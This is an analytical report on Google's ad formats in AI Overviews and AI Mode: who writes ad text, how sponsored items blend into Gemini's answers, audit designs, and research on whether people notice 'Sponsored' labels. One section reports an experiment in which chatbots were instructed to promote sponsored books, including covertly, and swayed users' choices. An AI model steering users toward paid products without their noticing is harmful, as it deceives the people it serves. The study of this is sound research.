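The design uses a single auction to choose both the suggestion and the ad. Advertisers report what a customer is worth to them, and the platform picks the pair that creates the most total value. The winner pays the usual second price, plus a charge for any effect its bid had on the choice of suggestion. Bhawalkar and colleagues proved that a simpler design, with separate auctions for the suggestion and the ad, can produce arbitrarily worse results.

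The running-shoe example also shows that a suggestion can increase value but reduce revenue. With no suggestion, the place would be worth $15 to the trail seller and $9 to the road seller, so the platform would collect $9. The trail suggestion raises the average value to $24, but it leaves only one interested advertiser in each case, so without a reserve price the platform would collect nothing. Bhawalkar and colleagues assume that the platform wants to create the most value, but a platform that wanted the most revenue might prefer not to find out which shoes the person needs.

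The paper makes no claim about the plans of its authors' employers. According to the paper, most popular search engines have policies against using commercial interests to choose suggested searches. A Google product for other companies' websites is an exception, because it lets publishers consider revenue when choosing the searches suggested on their pages.

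## The ad formats and who writes their text

Advertisers traditionally wrote their own search ads. Google's newer formats leave more of the writing to Gemini, and in some of them the advertiser cannot directly control part of the text. The table lists the formats roughly in order of how much Google's AI writes, with their status in early December 2026.

| Format | Where it appears | What the advertiser supplies | What Google's AI writes | Status |
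|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text ads | Results page, AI Overviews, AI Mode | Headlines and descriptions | Extra headlines and descriptions, if the advertiser agrees | Launched |
| Shopping ads | Results page, AI Overviews, AI Mode | Product data and pictures | Usually nothing | Launched |
| Sponsored retailer listings | AI Mode, below organic product recommendations | Product and shop details | Apparently nothing in the listing itself | Test |
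| Direct Offers | AI Mode | Promotions and limits on them | Bundled deals, once Google adds them | US pilot |
| Highlighted Answers | AI Mode, in a list of recommendations | Ordinary ad material | An AI explainer | US test |
| Conversational Discovery ads | AI Mode | Ordinary ad material | Ad text for the question, plus an AI explainer | US test |
| AI-powered Shopping ads | Results page | Product data and pictures | An explainer for each search | Due in the US in 2026, apparently not yet launched |
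| Business Agent for Leads | Results page | A website | Every reply in a chat | US open beta, in English |

### Text and Shopping ads

An advertiser writes several headlines and descriptions for a text ad, and Google's software chooses which to combine for each search. AI Max includes an optional setting called text customization, in which Google's AI adds more headlines and descriptions. According to Google's *About text customization in Search campaigns*, the software works from the advertiser's website, existing ads and keywords, and from the page the ad leads to. It takes some wording directly from this material and generates the rest.

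Practical Ecommerce, a trade site for online retailers, gives the example of an advertiser that bids on "clear storage bins". With AI Max on, Google can show the ad to someone who asks how clear bins differ from plastic ones, and can change the ad's text and the page it links to.

Advertisers can preview up to ten sample headlines and descriptions before they turn on text customization, and Google filters out words or themes they have told it to avoid, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Text Customization Asset Previews*. If they later go back to using only their own text, Google stops showing what its AI wrote, according to Google's *Text customization frequently asked questions*.

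A standard Shopping ad copies the title, price and picture from the retailer's product feed and adds no other text (PPC Land, 2026). The feed is a data file that the retailer uploads to Google's Merchant Center. Retailers that opt in to AI Max for Shopping, announced in April 2026, also let Google write text ads from the same data. These ads may appear without a product picture, even though they come from a Shopping campaign.

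In AI Mode, Google has changed the placement of Shopping ads more than their text. A Google sales presentation described in Digiday's *Pitch deck* placed text and Shopping ads below the first answer and included a plan to test them inside it in the last quarter of 2025. In May 2026 Brodie Clark, the search specialist who had spotted early ads in AI Overviews, wrote that sponsored products had previously appeared only at the end of an AI Mode answer and that Google was now mixing them with organic ones. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Shopping Ads In AI Mode (New Style?)* (2026) compared this with ordinary search, where Google already mixes some ads with organic results.

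At the end of August, Clark found a carousel ad, a scrollable row of products, in the middle of an answer, with more ads at the bottom. He later found a version with a single product. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode With Inline Shopping Carousel Ads & Single Ad Unit* (2026) published his screenshots, which show that the layouts existed but not how often Google used them.

Google said in October that people click sponsored and organic items in AI Mode's product lists at similar rates, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries & Multiturn Ads*. Business Today's *Google’s Search growth slips to 12%* reports a stronger claim from Google, that sponsored listings get more clicks than organic ones. Neither article gives the rates, and both claims are about product listings, which have pictures, so they are weak evidence about text ads.

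### Sponsored retailer listings and Direct Offers

In February 2026 Google announced a test of ads for shops that sell products AI Mode has already recommended. Srinivasan (2026), in *What to expect in digital advertising and commerce in 2026*, explains that AI Mode chooses the products for their relevance, without payment. Google then adds a section, marked as sponsored, showing retailers that stock them. If AI Mode recommended a tent, a camping shop could advertise as a place to buy it but would have no part in writing the recommendation.

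Srinivasan based the format on Google research with 4,773 people in the US, which found that AI Mode was more helpful for shopping when users could easily compare brands and stores. That is a good reason to show several stores, but it applies equally to unpaid listings. Google was also testing similar formats in other fields, such as travel.

Outsiders have since seen ads that fit Srinivasan's description. PPC Land reported that the analyst Glenn Gabe found "Sponsored stores" sections in AI Mode in March. In May, another user posted a screenshot of cards with only a shop's name, its logo and a price. Search Engine Roundtable could not tell whether these were a new format or a variation on one Google had already announced. Google doesn't seem to have said that the test is over.

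Direct Offers let a business show a deal to a shopper who seems ready to buy, without offering it to everyone else. Google has run them as a pilot with US advertisers since January 2026. Gap, L'Oréal and the pet-supplies retailer Chewy have taken part, and Google's demonstration showed a deal on bedding from the furniture retailer Wayfair. Advertisers can upload discounts, giveaways and local coupons.

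In May Google announced that Gemini would also put deals together. A retailer will supply a set of products and "guardrails" that limit what the software can offer. The retailer will also be able to use AI Brief to describe the customers it wants. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Max Adds New Brief And Text Disclaimer Controls* describes this tool as a way to guide the AI in ordinary language. Gemini will then build an offer for the particular search, choosing the terms of the deal as well as the words. A bedding shop might allow up to 15 percent off sheets bought with pillows. Gemini could then offer a deal on two sets to someone furnishing a guest room, and on a single set to a student moving into a dormitory.

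In the May announcement, Google also said that shoppers can complete a purchase without leaving AI Mode if the shop supports the Universal Commerce Protocol, a technical standard that connects retailers with AI shopping agents. Booking and Expedia would soon be able to show special offers to people planning trips, it said. There has been no sign since then that Direct Offers have moved beyond the pilot.

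### Ads that Gemini adapts to the question

Google announced four more formats in May 2026, and Gemini writes part or all of the text in each. To support the two designed for AI Mode, Google cited a survey in which 75 percent of people reported making faster, more confident decisions with AI Mode. Ipsos, a market-research firm, ran the survey for Google in December 2025 among 13,189 online shoppers who already used AI Overviews or AI Mode for shopping. People who found AI Mode unhelpful for shopping had probably stopped using it, so they weren't in the sample. The survey also measured how people felt AI Mode itself helped them, not whether ads written by Gemini did.

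A Highlighted Answer is an ad that appears as an item in a list of recommendations. In Google's example, someone asks for the best language apps for an upcoming trip, and AI Mode's list includes a sponsored entry for Duolingo. Google requires the ad to be highly relevant and of high quality but gives no threshold for either. Search Engine Roundtable commented that it "kind of looks like part of the answer", apart from the "Sponsored" label. Gemini, not the advertiser, writes the ad's AI explainer, a short text about the product.

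In Conversational Discovery ads, Gemini also adapts the advertiser's part of the ad to the question. Google's example is a person who wants a house that smells like a spa or a rainy forest and asks for "low-maintenance ways to make my home smell amazing". AI Mode writes its answer, and Google's software matches an ad to the conversation in the usual way, in this case an ad for a Pura fragrance diffuser.

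Gemini then bases the ad's text on the features that matter for this question. Because the person asked for something low-maintenance, it might mention how long a refill lasts, if Pura has supplied that detail. For someone who asked how to get rid of cooking smells in a large kitchen, it could write about the strength of the scent instead. Gemini puts the AI explainer next to this text, and Google labels the whole ad "Sponsored".

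Pura would not have to write or read either version before a customer saw it. Practical Ecommerce's *Takeaways on Google's New AI Ad Features* says that advertisers can't create these ads themselves and Google generates them from material they have submitted. The person asking about home fragrance could therefore see an ad with two pieces of text by Gemini, one promoting the diffuser for Pura and another that is supposed to assess it.

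Google was testing Highlighted Answers and Conversational Discovery ads on phones and computers in the US when it announced them, according to Search Engine Land's *Google tests new conversational ad formats in AI Mode and Search* (2026). At the end of October, Business Today still described Conversational Discovery ads and sponsored recommendations as formats Google planned to build. Neither seems to have fully launched since.

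AI-powered Shopping ads apply a similar idea to the ordinary results page. Google intends them for purchases that people research first, such as televisions and refrigerators. Someone who searches for an espresso machine would see relevant products, each with an explanation of why it might suit them. Gemini writes these explanations at the moment of the search. In May Google promised a US launch later in the year, and in August Search Engine Journal's *How To Advertise In Google AI Mode For Ecommerce* reported that the date was still to be confirmed.

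In a Business Agent for Leads ad, Gemini chats with potential customers on the advertiser's behalf. A lead is a potential customer the business can follow up with, and businesses usually collect leads through a form. In Google's example, a student comparing universities instead clicks "Chat" in an ad and asks questions, which Gemini answers using the university's website. The university can influence the answers by keeping its pages up to date, but it can't check each answer before the student reads it. If an old page still listed last year's tuition fees, Gemini could give the student the wrong price.

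### How Gemini writes an AI explainer

Google says that for each explainer, Gemini "evaluates and synthesizes information about a product or service". The company calls the result "independent", although it appears only as part of an ad. Google has given few details of how this works, and its announcement doesn't list the sources Gemini uses.

The user's question is clearly an input to the explainer, at least in AI-powered Shopping ads, where Gemini writes a new one for each search. AI Mode's answer is probably another input, because Google already considers it when choosing the ad, and an explainer written without it might contradict the text just above.

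It is harder to establish where the product facts come from. The advertiser's website and product feed are obvious candidates. For AI-powered Shopping ads, PPC Land also points to the Shopping Graph, Google's product database, which had more than 60 billion listings in April 2026. Gemini might also use independent reviews or other public web pages, which would matter to the reader. Suppose a maker of diffusers advertises refills that last a month, but customers complain that theirs ran out in two weeks. An explainer written only from the maker's material would repeat the claim without warning buyers about the complaints.

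Advertisers have much less control over an explainer than over the lines that text customization adds. PPC Land describes the explainer's content as outside the advertiser's direct input, and Google's announcement mentions no way to preview, write, edit, approve or decline it. Google recommends AI Max and Performance Max to businesses that want the new formats, so an advertiser could try to avoid explainers by not using either product. But the advertiser would lose most of the contextual matching that gets ads into AI answers, and Google doesn't promise that avoiding these products would prevent explainers.

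Digiday's *‘Trust becomes the product’* reported that some marketers were asking for a manual "kill switch" to deal with hallucinations, which are AI-generated false statements presented as fact. A retailer can correct a false claim in its own ad within minutes, but it may not find out if the same claim appears in an explainer generated by Gemini, because the explainer's text can differ from one search to the next.

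Advertisers can improve the information that Gemini is likely to use. Search Engine Journal advises retailers to replace a title like "Blue Shirt" with "Men's Blue Oxford Slim Fit Shirt, 100% Cotton", and to describe the material, the fit and even what the product is not right for. Describing what a product is not right for would help Gemini write a fair assessment, but it is the detail retailers have the least reason to supply, particularly if their competitors leave it out.

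In the summer of 2026, Google began testing something similar in ordinary text ads, adding AI-generated summaries under some advertisers' descriptions. A spokesperson called this "a small experiment" to see whether the added context helps people make better-informed decisions, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Tests AI Generated Summaries Under Descriptions*. Elevarus, a marketing agency, says that advertisers can't edit the summaries, which carry a warning that they might be wrong. Advertisers have had more say over the wording of text ads than of any other format, but if Google added summaries to all text ads, a business that had turned off text customization might still find a paragraph by Gemini in its ad.

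### Ads on follow-up answers

Google has not described any special text for multiturn ads, which appear on answers to follow-up questions. In Barry Schwartz's test, these ads were sponsored products, like those on the first answer.

When Google chooses ads for later answers, it can use the follow-up questions as well as the first one. Suppose the person who asked about home fragrance then asks which of the suggestions are safe around a cat. Google could take the cat into account when choosing an ad for the second answer. A company that lost the first auction also gets another chance.

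Google has not said whether multiturn ads can carry AI explainers. If they can, the explainer for a diffuser might also have to take the cat into account. A mistake about that would be more serious than a poor description of a scent, because some essential oils are poisonous to cats. Google has given no date for launching multiturn ads outside the US.

All these formats belong to Google Search. According to Digital Thrive AI's *Google Corrects Report Claiming Ads Are Coming To Gemini In 2026*, Dan Taylor denied an Adweek report that ads would arrive in the separate Gemini app in 2026. He said the app had no ads and Google had no current plans to add them.

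## What separates a sponsored placement from the generated answer

Gemini writes the answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and in Google's newest ad formats it also writes part of the ad. The answer and the ad can be separate in three senses. Selection is separate if payment doesn't affect which unpaid products and websites the answer names. Authorship is separate if the advertiser's words, the answer and Google's own advertising text come from identifiably different writers. Display is separate if readers can see where the answer stops and the ad starts. An ad could look just like part of the answer even if the advertiser had no influence over what the answer said.

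### Whether payment affects the answer

PPC Land's *Google AI Mode ads blend into answers* reports that Google and OpenAI both say advertising does not influence the substance of their AI answers. The article quotes OpenAI's statement that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", but only paraphrases Google's. Google's claim is consistent with Srinivasan's description of sponsored retailer listings, in which Google adds the paying shops only after AI Mode has picked the products.

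The way Google matches ads gives some support to the claim that payment doesn't influence the answer. Contextual matching chooses ads based on the content of the answer, so at least the substance of the answer must exist first. Google has described information passing from the answer to the ads, but not from the ads to the answer. Google also has a commercial reason to keep payment from influencing answers, since people might take their questions elsewhere if they thought companies had bought the recommendations.

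Advertising might still influence the generated answer in other ways. Outsiders can't see how Google's software ranks the products it finds, or what Google rewards its models for during training. For instance, they can't check whether the ranking software learns from clicks on ads as well as on organic results.

Advertising could also affect answers even if Google doesn't favour advertisers. Google tells retailers that want Shopping ads in AI Overviews to keep their product descriptions, prices and shipping details up to date. Retailers can use the same data for unpaid listings, so a shop that updates its data for an ad campaign may also get more unpaid recommendations.

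A single screenshot is little evidence of whether advertising influenced an AI Mode answer. In Barry Schwartz's conversation about foldable phones, as Rijo describes it, the unpaid list headed "The Top Foldable Phones" included the Samsung Galaxy Z Fold 8 at $1,599.99, and one of the four ads below the answer was for the same phone at the same price. Contextual matching would produce this overlap even if Samsung's advertising had no effect on the list. The list also included Apple's iPhone Duo, although none of the four ads was for an Apple phone.

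### What an audit would have to compare

A convincing audit would ask AI Mode the same questions while a company's ads were running and while they were off. It would need advertisers willing to turn their campaigns on and off in randomly chosen weeks and to leave their websites, prices and product data unchanged. The auditor would record whether each answer named the company, how high in the list the company appeared, how the answer described it and whether the answer linked to its site. The random timing matters because companies tend to advertise when they launch something, and a launch also brings reviews and news coverage that AI Mode may use in its answers.

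AI answers can vary from one run to the next, so the auditor would need a lot of them, especially to detect a small effect. Suppose AI Mode names a running shoe brand in 20 percent of answers when the brand isn't advertising. The auditor would need about 290 answers with the ads on and 290 with them off to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 30 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a rise to 22 percent would take about 6,500 of each. These figures assume that the answers are independent, which is optimistic if many come from the same week.

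Nobody appears to have published a test like this. The closest is a July 2026 study of about 50,000 commercial keywords by SE Ranking, which sells search-tracking software. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Shows Ads On 1 In 3 Commercial Keywords* reports that AI Mode showed a text ad for 29 percent of them. SE Ranking checked whether the answers for those keywords also cited the advertisers. They cited 11.53 percent of the advertisers' domains, but only 1.95 percent of the exact pages being advertised, according to Search Engine Land.

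AI Mode cited advertisers 11.53 percent of the time, so buying an ad doesn't guarantee a citation. To test whether it makes one more likely, SE Ranking compared advertisers with non-advertisers for the same queries. According to TechWyse's *Google AI Mode Serves Text Ads on 29% of Commercial Queries*, it matched them on domain trust, links from other websites and organic standing, and found that advertisers had no advantage.

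The study is useful evidence for Google's claim, but it falls well short of an audit. Search Engine Journal noted that SE Ranking gave too little detail for others to verify the matched comparison. If advertising brought a site more citations by improving its organic standing, matching on organic standing would hide the effect. The study also covers the sources an answer cites, not the products it recommends, which shoppers probably care about more. AI Mode could recommend a Samsung phone and cite only review sites.

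SE Ranking chose keywords likely to trigger text ads and checked them on a single date. Ads were most common on expensive keywords, appearing for 54 percent of those that cost at least $10 a click and 24 percent of those under $2. An audit should probably concentrate on the expensive ones, where Google would have the most to gain from favouring advertisers, but Search Engine Journal gives only one citation rate for the whole keyword set.

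SE Ranking also has a commercial interest in this result. Its sales page, *An AI Mode ads tracker*, has the heading "Buying the slot doesn’t buy the citation", which gives customers a good reason to track both ads and citations. The finding may still be right, but someone with no product to sell should try to replicate it.

Even the on-off test would miss a general tilt towards answers that recommend buying something. It could show whether advertising helps a particular company, but such a tilt would help advertisers as a group whether or not any one of them was running ads that week.

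### Who writes the words

In AI Mode, Google's software seems to combine an advertiser's headlines differently for almost every question. Adthena looked at 35,892 ads in AI Mode in the US over two weeks in August 2026 and never found an advertiser's finished headline repeated on two different questions. But nearly half of the ads contained a phrase that also appeared in the same advertiser's ads on at least five other questions.

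One advertiser's ad, shown for the question "best travel rewards credit card for everyday use", read "2026’s Best Travel Cards – 2026’s Top Credit Cards". When the question ended with "for travel" instead, the second half of the ad changed to "The Best Travel Credit Cards". The advertiser probably wrote all three phrases, although Google's AI could have written some of them if text customization was on. In either case, Google's software selected which phrases to show for each question.

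An ad's headline can sound like an answer. Adthena found a comparison site's ad that began "Best Car Insurance 2026" on a question about the best car insurer in the US. The headline repeated the word "best" from the question, but it was advertising copy that could be written without comparing any insurers. Nearly a quarter of the headlines in Adthena's sample used "best".

Some of the wording around ads comes from Google. The four phone ads in Schwartz's test appeared under the line "You might consider these related products:", which the advertisers don't seem to have written. The line reads like a suggestion from AI Mode.

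Gemini writes the AI explainer. Search Engine Journal reported after the October expansion that Google's help page now lists the material Gemini uses: the person's question, the AI response and public sources, including the advertiser's website. The page also confirms that advertisers can't edit the text or opt out of it.

An explainer draws on both the advertiser's website and the generated answer, but it is neither the advertiser's copy nor part of the unpaid answer. If the answer contains a mistake about a product, the explainer may repeat it, and a reader could take the repetition as confirmation. It is unclear whether Google's search system or its ad system writes the explainer. In its May announcement, Google mentions only "our Gemini model", and it hasn't said whether Gemini works under the same instructions in both systems.

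Since July 2026, Google has offered some information about how ads were made. Searchers can look for a "How this ad was made" section in an ad's three-dot menu, according to Advertising Law Updates' *Google Adds AI Transparency Features for Ad Placements*. Infostart's *Fontos segítséget kapunk a reklámok kapcsán* (2026) adds that Google automatically discloses when its own AI tools were used, while advertisers have to declare any others themselves. In some regions the notice will appear on the ad itself. If this covers explainers, readers will be able to find out that AI was used to make the ad, but apparently not which sentences came from Google and which from the advertiser.

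### The dispute over "independent"

Google calls the explainers in Conversational Discovery ads and Highlighted Answers "independent". It argues that people want to know how a product suits their own situation, and that an independent response alongside the advertiser's material "ensures transparency and builds trust". This argument has some merit, because a maker of fragrance diffusers has little reason to mention that its refills run out quickly, so text that the maker can't edit could be more honest than the ad around it.

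PPC Land takes the word to mean that the explainer is distinct from anything the advertiser controls, and in that sense the word is mostly accurate. The advertiser can influence the explainer by changing its own website but can't remove a sentence it dislikes.

Ordinarily, though, an independent assessment comes from someone with no stake in the sale. Google has a stake because it normally gets paid when somebody clicks the ad, and a warning about the refills would presumably reduce clicks. Its plans for the related AI-powered Shopping ads are openly promotional, and it tells advertisers that Gemini will write an explainer "highlighting why your product may be the right choice". Google doesn't call that explainer independent, so Gemini may have different instructions for the two kinds of explainer, but the announcement doesn't confirm this.

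Google showed searchers similar wording when it tested AI summaries in ordinary text ads. Search Engine Roundtable reproduced the notice, which read "Google AI responses are generated independently and can make mistakes". The notice doesn't specify what the responses are independent of. It seems useful mainly for making clear that the advertiser didn't write the summary, which is fair to the advertiser but doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether the summary is impartial.

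Debra Aho Williamson, founder of the research firm Sonata Insights, noticed that the text under a coffee-maker ad in AI Mode seemed to be written by AI rather than the advertiser. "That blending of organic and sponsored is what is troubling for me," she wrote, according to MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026). Her concern is reasonable, because people who discount what companies say about their own products may not think to discount a paragraph in the same style as the answer they have just read.

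Reed Donaldson, a manager at QuinStreet, took the other side in the same discussion. He argued that ads are everywhere and that Google already moves irrelevant ones down, so a product that meets a real need deserves its place. This is a fair defence of relevant ads in general, but it doesn't address authorship, since a relevant product can still come with a one-sided description.

Outsiders could test part of this by comparing what Gemini writes about a product in unpaid answers with the explainer for the same product. For example, an unpaid answer might describe a language app as good for vocabulary but weak on grammar, while the explainer mentions only the vocabulary. One such pair might be chance, but the same pattern across hundreds of products would be strong evidence that Gemini describes products more favourably in ads. The AI Mode formats are only in US tests for now, so there may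 not be enough examples. Google has released no figures on how often explainers mention a drawback.

### How the placements look

Readers can't see how Google chose an ad or who wrote it, so they have to rely on its position, appearance and label to tell it apart from the generated answer.

| Placement | Position | What sets it apart besides the label | What the "Sponsored" label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
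| Ad above an AI Overview | Before the answer starts | It is outside the answer | A group of text ads |
| Carousel below an AI Mode answer | After the answer ends | A heading and a row of product cards | The whole row |
| Carousel inside an AI Mode answer | Between parts of the answer | A row of product cards | The whole row, or only some products in a mixed row |
| Highlighted Answer | In a list of recommendations | Little or nothing | One item |

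An ad above an AI Overview is the easiest to recognise because it appears before the answer starts. PPC Land notes that since October 2025, Google has also kept a "Sponsored results" label on screen while people scroll through text ads, and has added a control that hides all of them at once.

The carousels in Schwartz's test were also fairly distinct from the answer. AI Mode ended its answer with a warning that AI can make mistakes and a row of feedback buttons, followed by one "Sponsored" label, the heading about related products and the four cards. A carousel in the middle of an answer, like the one Brodie Clark found in August 2026, doesn't have that boundary because the answer continues below it. It is still a separate row, but AI Mode also uses product cards for unpaid recommendations.

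In October 2026 Google tested a version that removed even the separate row. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products* shows paid and unpaid products in one carousel, under a line reading "Sponsored" and "All products". Schwartz, who writes about Google Search for a living, couldn't tell from the screenshots whether the items under "All products" were ads. A Google spokesperson called the format an experiment and said "All sponsored listings are labeled". That may well be true, but the label isn't much use here if a specialist can't tell which products it covers.

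Sometimes the paid and unpaid items are the same product. PPC Land reported that Glenn Gabe clicked on a pair of men's chinos in AI Mode in March 2026 and found a sponsored Gap listing at $29 above an organic Gap listing for the same trousers at the same price. A shopper would pay the same either way, but Gap would normally pay Google only for a click on the sponsored listing.

### Duolingo on a list of language apps

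A Highlighted Answer is the hardest placement to tell apart from the generated answer. Google's example is a list of language apps for a trip that includes a sponsored entry for Duolingo. The entry answers the same question as the unpaid apps on the list, and a reader would naturally take it as a suggestion too.

Google's software selected the unpaid app for its relevance, and Gemini describes it using material from the web. Duolingo appears because it had an ad that met Google's standards and presumably won an auction. Its entry combines Duolingo's advertising material with an AI-generated explainer. Duolingo normally pays Google if the reader clicks on its entry, while the other app's maker pays nothing for a click. The reader can't see these differences directly or, as PPC Land points out, infer them from the ad's position, so the "Sponsored" label is the only sign that Duolingo's entry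 is an ad.

Google didn't say in its announcement whether the sponsored entry lengthens the list or replaces an unpaid one. Suppose AI Mode would have recommended five apps without the ad. Adding Duolingo as a sixth would leave the unpaid selection intact, but showing only four of the five plus Duolingo would mean that payment had pushed an app out of the answer, even though Google's software ranked the unpaid apps without considering money. It is also unclear what happens if Duolingo is already one of the five. Google might list it twice, or it might charge Duolingo for a recommendation it would have received for free.

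The language-app list comes from Google's publicity, but a very similar list has appeared in ordinary use. In May 2026 the entrepreneur Juozas Kaziukenas told AI Mode "I want to buy a new coffee maker" and got a list of models with a paid one in the middle. The paid one had a picture, name, price, star rating and shop like the others, and only a small "Sponsored" tag set it apart. MediaPost identified it as a Highlighted Answer, while PPC Land called it a sponsored product card.

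The answer's sources included the food website Serious Eats, and a reader who missed the tag might assume that one of them had recommended the paid model too. Kaziukenas argued more broadly that "once ads appear mid-conversation they are influencing how users read the answer". If he is right, an ad among Google's unpaid recommendations could change what people conclude from the list even if payment had no influence on those recommendations.

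The similar click rates that Google reports for sponsored and organic products come from internal US data for 20 August to 3 September 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. Google presents them alongside research in which people found the ads highly relevant. Relevant ads could explain the similar rates, but so could many people overlooking the label and clicking on ads as readily as on anything else in the list. Deciding between these explanations would require evidence of whether people noticed the label.

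## Whether people notice the label, and what the law requires of it

In AI Mode, the word "Sponsored" may be all that distinguishes an ad from an unpaid recommendation. Many people fail to recognise ads even on Google's ordinary results page, and the first experiments suggest that ads inside AI-written answers are harder to spot. US, EU and UK laws require companies to make ads recognisable, but no regulator appears to have decided how that requirement applies to a paid item in an AI-written list.

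### Recognising ads on Google's results page

For its *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* (2025), the UK communications regulator Ofcom showed people a Google search. Only 51 percent identified the top results as sponsored links, according to YouthLink Scotland's *AI is on the rise*. People over 65 did best, at 59 percent, compared with 37 percent of those aged 16 to 24.

People seem to overestimate their ability to recognise advertising. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 81 percent of the 7,533 UK adults surveyed in autumn 2025 were confident that they could. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the confidence question covered advertising in general and Ofcom had changed its survey methods in between.

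The recognition test used Google's own design, so it is more relevant than most laboratory work. But Ofcom's report covers 2024, before Google redesigned the label, and the test was about ordinary search results, not AI answers.

### Experiments with AI-written answers

Liao, Sun and Evans (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested ads in AI overviews on 303 people. They varied whether the ad had a sponsorship disclosure and which of four positions the ad appeared in. People were less likely to recognise an ad placed inside the overview, even when it had a disclosure. Lower recognition was also associated with a higher intention to buy, which gives advertisers a reason to prefer a label that few people notice.

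This is the closest published test of Google's format, but it is small, with only about 38 people for each of its eight combinations of label and position. The abstract omits the recognition rates and the wording of the disclosure. The ads were presumably mock-ups, since outsiders can't remove the labels from Google's real ones.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran a larger experiment in a mock-up bookshop. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. Each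 participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| What participants used | Disclosure | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | None | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | None | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | None | 61.2% | 17.9% |
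| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books without being noticed | None | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The labels and warning roughly doubled detection but made little difference to what people chose. The drop from 61.2 to 55.5 percent was too small to distinguish from chance. But with about 400 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a real drop of as much as 12 points.

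The detection score probably understates how many people saw the label. Participants had to say whether the system was biased, so someone who read "Sponsored" but thought the chatbot's advice was fair would have scored zero. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people may not have connected a book's sponsorship with bias in the chatbot.

Another result suggests that participants did not fully take in the label. They could keep their book or swap it for $1, and they made this choice again after the researchers told them which books were sponsored. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the labelled group, almost exactly as much as in the two unlabelled groups whose chatbot had promoted sponsored books. Some people in the labelled group apparently reacted to the sponsorship as new information, although the researchers' explanation may also have told them more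 about the chatbot's instructions than the label had.

These results don't transfer directly to AI Mode. The chatbot had instructions to sell particular books, whereas Google says that advertising does not influence its answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found no publicly documented commercial system that discloses an open auction for putting sponsored content into the generated text. The bookshop's neutral chatbot, which only listed sponsored books first, is more like Google's product carousels, but it had no labels, so its results can't be used to judge whether labels work in carousels. Google's AI explainers are closer to the chatbot that promoted books, because Gemini writes them to accompany an ad.

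Asking people whether they remember a label is also an unreliable test. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which one group saw a label saying they were talking to an AI, another saw a disclosure that the chatbot intended to persuade them, and a control group saw neither. Afterwards, 97.8 percent of the first group remembered the AI label and 79.1 percent of the second remembered the disclosure, but 29.5 percent of the control group also said they remembered an AI label. Nearly all of them knew they had talked to a chatbot, so they may have assumed there had been a label. People who know that Google shows ads could make the same mistake about the "Sponsored" label.

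According to its title, that paper found that disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion. The labels in the bookshop did not clearly reduce it, possibly because "Sponsored" discloses a payment but leaves people to work out how the payment might affect the advice.

### Two explanations for similar click rates

Search Engine Journal reported that Google claims people are comfortable with ads in AI Mode, citing similar click rates for sponsored and organic products in two weeks of its US data. Those click rates don't measure whether people notice the label.

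If people clicked on 4 percent of the sponsored items they saw and 4 percent of the unpaid ones, it could be because everyone notices the label and the ads are as useful as the unpaid items. This is plausible, since Google's auction favours ads that it expects people to click on. Google hasn't published the actual rates.

But the average would also be 4 percent if half of the people overlooked the label and clicked on 5 percent of the ads, while the other half noticed it and clicked on 3 percent.

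The comparison could also depend on where the items appeared. If sponsored products tended to come first in a row, they might get extra clicks for that reason alone, and Google hasn't said whether it accounted for this. Its two weeks of data also include the end of August, when Brodie Clark found carousel ads in the middle of answers, so the average may combine different layouts.

Google could distinguish between the two explanations by showing the same ads in the same positions to two randomly chosen groups, one with the present label and the other with a label that is almost impossible to miss, such as a shaded box headed "Advertisement". If half of the people overlook the present label, as in the example, the click rate should be 4 percent in the first group and about 3 percent in the second. That would mean about a quarter of the first group's clicks depended on people not realising that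 the item was an ad.

If the rate stayed at 4 percent, Google would still need to find out whether people had noticed the ordinary label or just didn't mind who had paid. It could ask some people in each group to pick out the paid items from a mix of paid and unpaid ones. Unlike asking whether they remember the label, this would also catch people who guess. There have been earlier experiments with disclosure in search. *Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception* (2019), for example, studied mobile search ads designed to resemble the surrounding content. Google has not published a test like this for AI Mode.

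Whether people notice the label also matters to advertisers. A column in Search Engine Journal (2026) argues that if sponsored and organic products perform alike, companies have every reason to buy places in AI answers. Its author discloses running a company that measures visibility in those answers. If many clicks come from people who missed the label, advertisers might be paying for visitors who would be annoyed to learn they had clicked on an ad.

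### How Google has changed the label

Google replaced the label "Ad" with "Sponsored" on mobile search in 2022. Since 2024 it has changed where the label appears and, in at least one test, what it means. In an experiment in early 2025, Google put "Sponsored" on some links even though advertisers did not pay for clicks on them. Ginny Marvin said the links had the label because they led to commercial searches, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Label Search Results As Sponsored* (2025). People can't easily learn what a label means if Google uses it both for ads and for links that lead to ads.

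The largest change was the "Sponsored results" heading of October 2025, which covers a group of up to four text ads. Shopping ads got the heading "Sponsored products". Google said the new label was larger and made clear which results were sponsored. Its tests showed that the design helped people navigate the top of the page, but Google didn't say in its announcement whether more people recognised the ads.

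The headings can also appear above or below an AI Overview, where the ads are grouped separately. A heading works less well when Google places a single ad among unpaid recommendations, because it would also apply to the recommendations around the ad. The sponsored coffee maker that Juozas Kaziukenas found in AI Mode had its own small tag instead.

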